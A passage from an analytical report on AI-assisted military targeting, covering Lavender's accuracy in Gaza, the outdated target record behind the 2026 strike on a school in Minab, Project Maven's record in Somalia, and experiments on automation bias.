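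The sources describe the first kind of check, on people Lavender had already marked. A sample of marked people already reflects the base rate, so a low base rate does not by itself make the 90% figure wrong. The sample of 300 people was also large enough that chance alone would usually shift a result of 90% by no more than three or four percentage points.

The weak point is how the staff decided whether a marked person was a militant. According to +972, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If they counted a police officer as affiliated, the system could be rated 90% accurate while marking many people who never fought. If they relied on the same phone records that had produced the score, they would have repeated some of the score's mistakes. A better test would have used evidence that had played no part in the score, such as captured membership records,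 and counted only people whom the laws of war allow an army to attack.

The length of Lavender's list is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. If 90% of the 37,000 people marked were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. But the Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if Lavender had found all of them, they would make up only 68% to 81% of the list. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for some of the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. The 90% figure may also have been right for an earlier, shorter list, but it is less likely to have been right for all 37,000 people under a strict definition of a fighter.

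### Could scoring make targeting more careful?

The military argues that these tools make mistakes less likely. An analyst who can compare intercepted calls, satellite images and informants' reports in one place may notice a contradiction that would be missed in separate files. For example, a record that a phone has changed hands could save its new owner from being targeted by mistake. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, describes the Gospel and Lavender as aids for creating target profiles, which are then analyzed. If the tools are used that way, a wrong suggestion would waste some of an analyst's time.

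Some users thought the software was fairer than people. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier: "The machine did it coldly." He had a point, because a grieving officer's hatred could not raise an individual's score. But commanders could lower the threshold for everyone, and B. remembered the atmosphere after 7 October as "painful and vindictive".

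Faster analysis makes targeting more careful only if people use the time saved for checking. Several officers reported that checking decreased instead. The requirement for human intelligence fell from two sources to one and sometimes none, and B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about three times as many per day as in its 2021 operation. RUSI concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

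People further up the chain could not easily make up for a poor check, because commanders had no way to tell which names came from a score and be more sceptical of them. A former senior military official told the *Post* that reports to commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Another doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks critics blame the software too much. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), he argues that if things are going wrong, it is because people have set the wrong rules. Much of the evidence supports him. Kingsley found that an order issued on 7 October let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly, it would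 not have protected a militant's children if the army bombed him at home.

But the software also made those rules easier to carry out. A policy of bombing tens of thousands of junior militants in their homes requires tens of thousands of names and addresses, and officers could not have researched them all individually. Relying on people to do this research had limited how many people the army could attack. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had written in a 2021 book that people were a "bottleneck" in producing targets.

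The estimates of civilian deaths had similar problems. Kingsley reports that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers then usually assumed that a particular building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If phone use in a sector had fallen by 80%, they would expect 4 people in a building that had housed 20 before the war. But phone use also falls when the power fails, and families who stay often crowd together, so the building might have been full. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model.

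The information could also be hours old. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

The military says the tools reduced civilian deaths. Comparing its estimates with the actual results of strikes could help to check this, but 11 officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

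## An outdated target record and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once belonged to a naval base, and the US military's target database still listed it as military roughly ten years after a wall was built between the school and the base. Satellite images showed the change, and an American analyst had noticed it. Officers in Gaza had described a similar error, in which software marked the wrong man because an old record still tied his phone to a militant.

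The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the evidence about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They largely agree that the record was out of date but disagree about who knew this and whether software made things worse.

### What Maven does

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began with people labelling drone images by hand, now has two main parts. One is computer vision software, which engineers train on drone and satellite images to pick out objects such as vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines information from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one display. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and that the data company Palantir replaced it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which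 supplies the US military with satellite imagery, adopted the project, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

Computer vision can detect a vehicle without establishing who is inside. In October 2019, during the American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor called Barakat said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, as Shabibi (2026) also reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and never released the results of a second review.

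The military first publicly linked individual strikes to Maven in February 2024, after attacks in Iraq. It later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student.

By the time of the Iran war, Maven did more than detect objects. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that during the planning it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, powered part of the system. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude and Maven together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In the New York Times's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, however, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues wrote that Claude does not directly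 create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Both descriptions could be right if "suggesting" a target often meant selecting and ranking places already in a database. Maven would then also have used whatever labels those places had. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, said people always make the final decision about what to shoot.

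### From naval building to school

Satellite images from 2013 show roads running from the rest of the base to the building that later became the school, according to a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive. By September 2016, the building had been partitioned off from the base. The Washington Post's analysis dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

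The building also began to look like a school. Barnes and colleagues describe images in which the nearby watchtowers are gone, there are three public entrances, a sports field is painted on the asphalt, and the walls are blue and pink. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN that dozens of people seem to be playing in the courtyard in an image from December 2025.

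The school also had a website. Archived copies show that the school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority, but neither the school's pupils nor its location made it a lawful target.

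### The morning of the strike

The most detailed reconstruction comes from the news agency AP. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and the sky was clear. After bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40, the school's staff decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing.

Accounts differ on when the strike happened. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, and a satellite image taken about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. But a father who lost two sons, aged seven and eight, in the strike told the Washington Post that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first explosion knocked him down.

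The number of missiles is also uncertain. A Bloomberg investigation in September found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, but AP could not verify how many hit it. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, and NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that one was a health clinic. Barnes and colleagues note that the United States is the only country in the conflict that uses Tomahawks.

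Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, and Iranian officials soon reported a total of at least 175 dead. Cohen and colleagues cite Iranian state media for a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that at least 165 civilians died.

The best count is probably from Airwars, which spent months checking names. It identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. AP describes 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so some reports may have mistaken that total for the number of children killed.

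### A correction in the wrong system

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency that must keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. When an entry is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer satellite images.

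In 2019 an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed that a school now stood at the site in Minab. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Katrina Manson reported this for Bloomberg in June, in an article that appears in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026). People reviewed the site several times over the following years without correcting the database. The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst also told one other person.

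The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in updates. Its replacement, MARS, will use machine learning and automate more of the work, but it is years late. At least two databases where analysts record what they see in images have never been linked to MIDB. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020, according to The Decoder.

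Updating old records is possible but slow. In the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria were 10 to 20 years out of date, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct them by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there, which took more than a year. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Choosing which records to maintain therefore involved judging what mattered, although nobody had decided that a school in Minab was unimportant.

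The American military had made a similar mistake before. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had used old maps, and military planners assumed the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because his staff were spread too thin.

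### Where the accounts conflict

Journalists learned about the causes of the Minab strike in stages. Two reports in July drew on CNN's sources. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) summarises the first, which concerned warnings about old data. The second was Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in the unpublished review. Erfan (2026) summarises that investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter that openly campaigns against the Trump administration.

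| When | Account | What its sources said went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March | New York Times (Barnes and colleagues) | The DIA supplied an outdated label and nobody caught it; new technology was an unlikely cause |
| March | The Washington Post | The building was on a target list, perhaps as a factory; older targets may not have had fresh vetting |
| June | Bloomberg (ИноСМИ) | An analyst's note never reached the target database |
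| July | CNN (Cohen) | Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data |
| July | AP | The people who developed targets did not know that the building was a school |
| September | Bloomberg (Erfan) | Speed, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed, along with old intelligence |

Accounts differ on what the Americans thought they were hitting. Barnes and colleagues report that the DIA's coding labelled the school building itself as a military target. A source told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot.

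The preliminary inquiry found that Centcom officers had used outdated DIA data to create the coordinates for the strike. This suggests that the target record was wrong, not that a missile meant for a depot went astray. In Suchman's terms, the missile was probably accurate in the sense that it hit what the crew aimed at.

AP and CNN gave different accounts of what people knew, but both can be true. AP's source, a US official, said the people who developed the targets did not know the building was used as a school. CNN's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders had ignored warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date. A warning that a record is old doesn't show what has changed since, so a commander who saw one would have had reason to doubt the label but no particular reason to think of a school. If most of the Iranian records carried the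 same warning, it would not have made this one stand out.

CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. CNN's sources say the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts, which commanders bypassed. Bloomberg's sources say some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. Perhaps the alerts appeared in one system and the staff were looking at another, or perhaps the alerts concerned only the age of a record, while the staff also expected Maven to flag contradictions. The published accounts do not settle this. It matters because commanders ignoring warnings would be a different failure from staff relying on warnings that never came.

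If the staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that someone or something had checked the record, that would be a form of automation bias. In the Belgrade case, military planners had made the same assumption about the CIA.

### Speed and the people who could have checked

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure describes the whole campaign, and planners had worked on many of the targets long before. But hundreds of locations were added in the last few weeks before the strikes, and Bloomberg reported that Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

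Checking the targets would have taken time, but it was feasible. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent satellite image and a public map, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 people. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Trained analysts may have been scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told reporters that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He also thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

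Current US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder notes that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step.

The military case for speed is that hitting many targets at once leaves the enemy less able to strike back. That is a serious reason to hurry against missile launchers, but a weaker one for a building beside a naval base. The team that killed Ahmadi in Kabul feared losing sight of his car, but a building will be in the same place the next day. Boats and sailors might have left Minab during a delay, and commanders needed to weigh that risk against the chance that an old label was wrong.

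Fewer people than before had the job of raising that possibility. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

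The cuts also affected the "no-strike list", where the Pentagon records schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the center's staff had to stop updating the list, which people at the Pentagon already knew was out of date.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. The evidence is less clear for Minab. The wrong label remained from 2019 until 2025, including about three years when the programme existed, so the cuts did not create the error. But they removed people who might have found it in the weeks before the war, when Minab had become much more likely to be attacked.

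### How much was Maven's fault?

Early reports mostly cleared the software. Officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. Bloomberg's September report, however, listed overreliance on AI among the contributing causes. The headline of Erfan's summary says the Pentagon blamed AI, which overstates the findings the summary describes.

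Semafor's argument is plausible as a claim about what software could do. Software is well suited to comparing old and new images of a building or looking up an address on a public map. But Maven was already in use, and the mistake was not caught. A system can correct a label only if someone has given it the relevant evidence and told it to look for contradictions. Semafor also blames people for missing "subtle changes" in the images, which seems inconsistent with the painted sports field and with the fact that an analyst spotted the school in 2019.

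Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point is fair regarding the label, since the DIA maintained the database. But the reply is weaker on what some Centcom staff apparently believed Maven was doing for them. A display that combines many sources can make an old entry look as current as a new one. If Palantir or the military knew that users expected a check that did not exist, somebody should have corrected them.

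After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. The function is meant to flag errors "that human review missed". Its addition suggests that such a check was feasible, but does not prove that Palantir had a duty to supply it earlier, because companies often improve a product after an accident whether or not they were to blame. The function's usefulness will depend on what it can search. If analysts' notes are still kept in tools with no link to Maven, the failure of 2019 could happen again.

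Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon moved in this direction with a new programme for AI agents. The military also revised its targeting doctrine in April. Manson reports that under the unpublished document, which Bloomberg saw, the whole targeting system is to share standardised intelligence and not depend on local databases.

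### Why better sensors would not have saved the school

Nobody has reported that a satellite camera failed. The images were causally independent of analysts' beliefs, since a belief about the base could not put a sports field on the ground. The planners reportedly used images that were seven years old, but images from 2019 would have been taken at least two years after the wall and the play area appeared. Even the old images were therefore complete enough that they should have raised doubts.

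The error was in the stored category. Somebody had once classified the building as military, probably correctly, and the classification stayed in the database after it stopped being true. Calling the sensor biased would therefore point to the wrong fix. Sharper cameras or more frequent satellite passes would have produced more evidence that the building was a school, but that evidence would still have had to reach the database.

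The English speed cameras also had this fault, but their stored speed limit was out of date only for moments, while the label in Minab was out of date for about a decade.

Old labels become dangerous through simple arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of military sites that pass into civilian use each year. If nobody updates the records, the chance that a label is still right after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)^*t*.

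Suppose that one site in 500 changes each year, so that *r* is 0.002. The chance that a ten-year-old label is still correct is then 0.998^10, or about 98%. Among 1,000 targets with labels that old, about 20 would now be civilian, compared with about two if the labels were a year old. This rate is invented, and real sites do not all change at the same pace, but the example shows why a commander who checks a few old records and finds them all correct should not conclude that it is safe to use a thousand of them.

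The calculation also implies a remedy that needs no new sensor. Once a label reaches a certain age, a database could treat it as provisional and block approval of a strike until somebody confirms what is at the site. On the *Vincennes*, the standing label "assumed enemy" meant that an airliner was treated as hostile unless shown otherwise. A target record without an expiry date does much the same to a building, except that the people inside don't know they are on a list.

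An expiry date would require analysts to spend time confirming thousands of sites that had not changed, and commanders in a hurry might override the block, as they reportedly overrode the warnings. But they would at least have to override it for a named site, which would leave a record.

### The investigation and its delay

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. By 11 March, the military's preliminary inquiry had pointed to the United States, and a general from outside Centcom then led a formal investigation. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The general had already submitted a first version in April, and Centcom kept it for further review.

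In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth had said the report would come out at the right time. Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. In September the Pentagon would still say only that the incident was under investigation. It had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month.

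Cohen found that the military had also skipped a standard step. After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally study all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened, but by early July nobody had ordered them to do so for Minab. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace this step. Cohen's other sources said both could have happened at the same time, and that Centcom had "locked down" what it learned from interviews, so commanders still launching strikes could not use it to avoid further mistakes. If they are right, the military again kept a correction from people who needed it.

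According to Erfan, a UN fact-finding mission concluded, without waiting for the Pentagon, that the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. A later section covers the law on verifying targets.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is one strike, and it cannot show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common. Airwars has tried to answer the broader question with older data. In November 2026 Shabibi used its records to compare American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with strikes in the two years after. The arrival date comes from Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the main figures:

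| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people (153 × 25/64). The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike.

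Even the higher rate might be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap about this large would appear perhaps one time in five even if the underlying risk had not changed. The death counts are also minimums, which depend on how many incidents people reported.

The biggest difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a standard that had required near certainty before a strike. Looser rules alone could explain both more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. Maven could also have helped commanders carry out more strikes, and so be partly responsible for some of the deaths that seem to come from a busier campaign. Comparing the periods before and after Maven arrived cannot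 separate these possibilities. It also cannot rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The data do support the more modest conclusion that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced civilian harm. That is a fair reply to people who promote such systems as making war more precise.

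A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. Failing that, researchers could find a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was not introduced, and subtract the change in harm there from the change in Somalia. Iraq and Syria are unsuitable because Maven was introduced there in the same month as in Somalia.

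## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice

Researchers can't rerun a war without Maven to see what difference it made, but in an experiment they can give some people a machine's advice, withhold it from others and decide in advance when the advice will be wrong. This lets them measure both automation bias, which investigators of incidents such as the 2021 Kabul strike could only infer, and the opposite mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

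### An aid that failed twelve times in a hundred

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each made eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

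The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure in the third row was calculated by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
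| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown that the instructions were wrong. Psychologists call missing an event an omission error and obeying a wrong instruction a commission error.

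In Skitka's figures, the students with the aid did better over all 100 events than those without it. The published abstract says that the people without an aid outperformed those with one, but the figures support this only for the twelve events on which the aid failed.

Whether such an aid helps depends on how often it fails. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy when the aid is right, *h* the loss when it fails, and *w* the share of events on which it fails. The aid helps overall if (1 − *w*)*g* > *wh*, which means

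*w* < *g* / (*g* + *h*).

Here *g* is about 0.13 and *h* about 0.52, so the limit is about 0.2. If people kept behaving the same way, an aid that failed on more than a fifth of events would be worse than no aid.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was really 94%. But those who felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Doubting a machine in general is evidently not enough to make people check it at the right moment.

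### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. They ran one experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and another with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, each with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

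The robot agreed with participants half the time, at random. It told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously.

Participants reversed their first judgement in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online when the robot disagreed, but almost never when it agreed. When it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. When it agreed, they became about 16 points more confident, though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People reversed 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box.

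Changing an answer after a disagreement is not always irrational. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about a question with two possible answers, the chance that the person is right is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

A person who is right 72% of the time should switch when an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees, because the person's chance of being right drops to 22%. If the adviser is guessing, *q* is 0.5 and the chance stays at 72%. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own, so switching made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent without any evidence. They could not find out otherwise, because nobody told them which answers were right.

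The experiments also lacked a human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer more to a machine than to a person. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 American military cadets, who worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, about half of each group changed their choice (20 of 41 with the robot, 10 of 21 with the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed only because the researchers asked again.

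### Knowledge of AI and skill at the task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked who is most likely to follow a machine's advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

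In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right. In a control condition, participants received no suggestion.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

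The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than the paper's title implies, because it counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who perform that poorly at a task should often take advice. The switching rate was 18% among participants who got every practice round right and more than 25% among those who got none right.

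In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they looked at whether the advice was right, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check it. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, they estimated that the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%.

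Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The difference may also reflect skill, since the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, although practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

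### Experts who follow wrong advice

Professional experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but even very experienced people are often misled. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such research, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

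A missed detection can have the same effect as a false alarm. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists who worked without the AI had a sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) 32% higher than those who used it.

Police officers who check face recognition results have a similar problem. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which people compared pairs of faces shown with labels from an invented algorithm. They tended to follow the labels even when researchers had told them not to. The paper's own experiment found that people relied on the algorithm more when they were hurried.

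The layout of the screen also affects whom people pick. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) copied the Italian police's search system, which always returns 50 candidates. They asked 180 people with no police training to look for a face they had just seen. When that person was not on the list, participants picked out fewer innocent people if they saw several faces at once than if they saw one at a time. Research on witness line-ups, in which people usually choose from six to ten faces, has generally found the reverse. Detroit's rule that officers must show photographs one at a time may therefore suit witnesses but not examiners who review the software's candidates.

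### People who ignore good advice

The largest experimental study of military personnel found no sign that they favoured the machine. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and a colleague built a close replica of an AI targeting system. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the colleague's account, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The colleague also complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

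This strongly challenges the idea that soldiers naturally defer to AI. But the experiments compared how willing participants were to approve a strike, not how often they were wrong, so the participants may have been suitably careful about the machine or too trusting of the officers. They also faced no quota and no superior demanding targets. The officers who described 20-second checks on Lavender's names may have approved the names because of such pressure, whatever they thought of the software.

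Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians often under-relied on the AI, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful. The researchers say that it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they report 1,592 such trials for the civilians, about as many as all the easier rounds in which civilians received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

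They also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of under-reliance, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The navy's investigation does not support that account. Aegis recorded the correct altitude, which the crew misreported, but the aircraft's label was "unknown – assumed enemy".

Other research supports the general point better. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises earlier work on machines that diagnose or predict. As these machines become more reliable, people depend on them more, but the increase is smaller than the improvement warrants.

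Under-reliance matters because the advice is often useful. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people the same 50 media articles to analyse under time pressure. Those with AI tools for searching and summarising made better assessments than those without, and their probability estimates were closer to experts' estimates. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography experiment in which accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By the earlier formula, that AI would help on balance unless it were wrong about three-quarters of the time or more. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the limit would be an error rate a little under 60%.

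Ideally, a person and a machine together would do better than either alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that this requires the person to correct the machine's errors and defer to it when the person is wrong. Skitka's students got 88.7 of the 100 events right with the aid, compared with 83.7 without it, but this was barely better than the 88 they would have got right by obeying it every time. If they had followed its correct instructions and caught its failures as well as the unaided students did, they would have got almost all 100 right. In face matching, the results are often worse. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that the algorithm alone beat most people even when they had its help.

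### Which safeguards have worked

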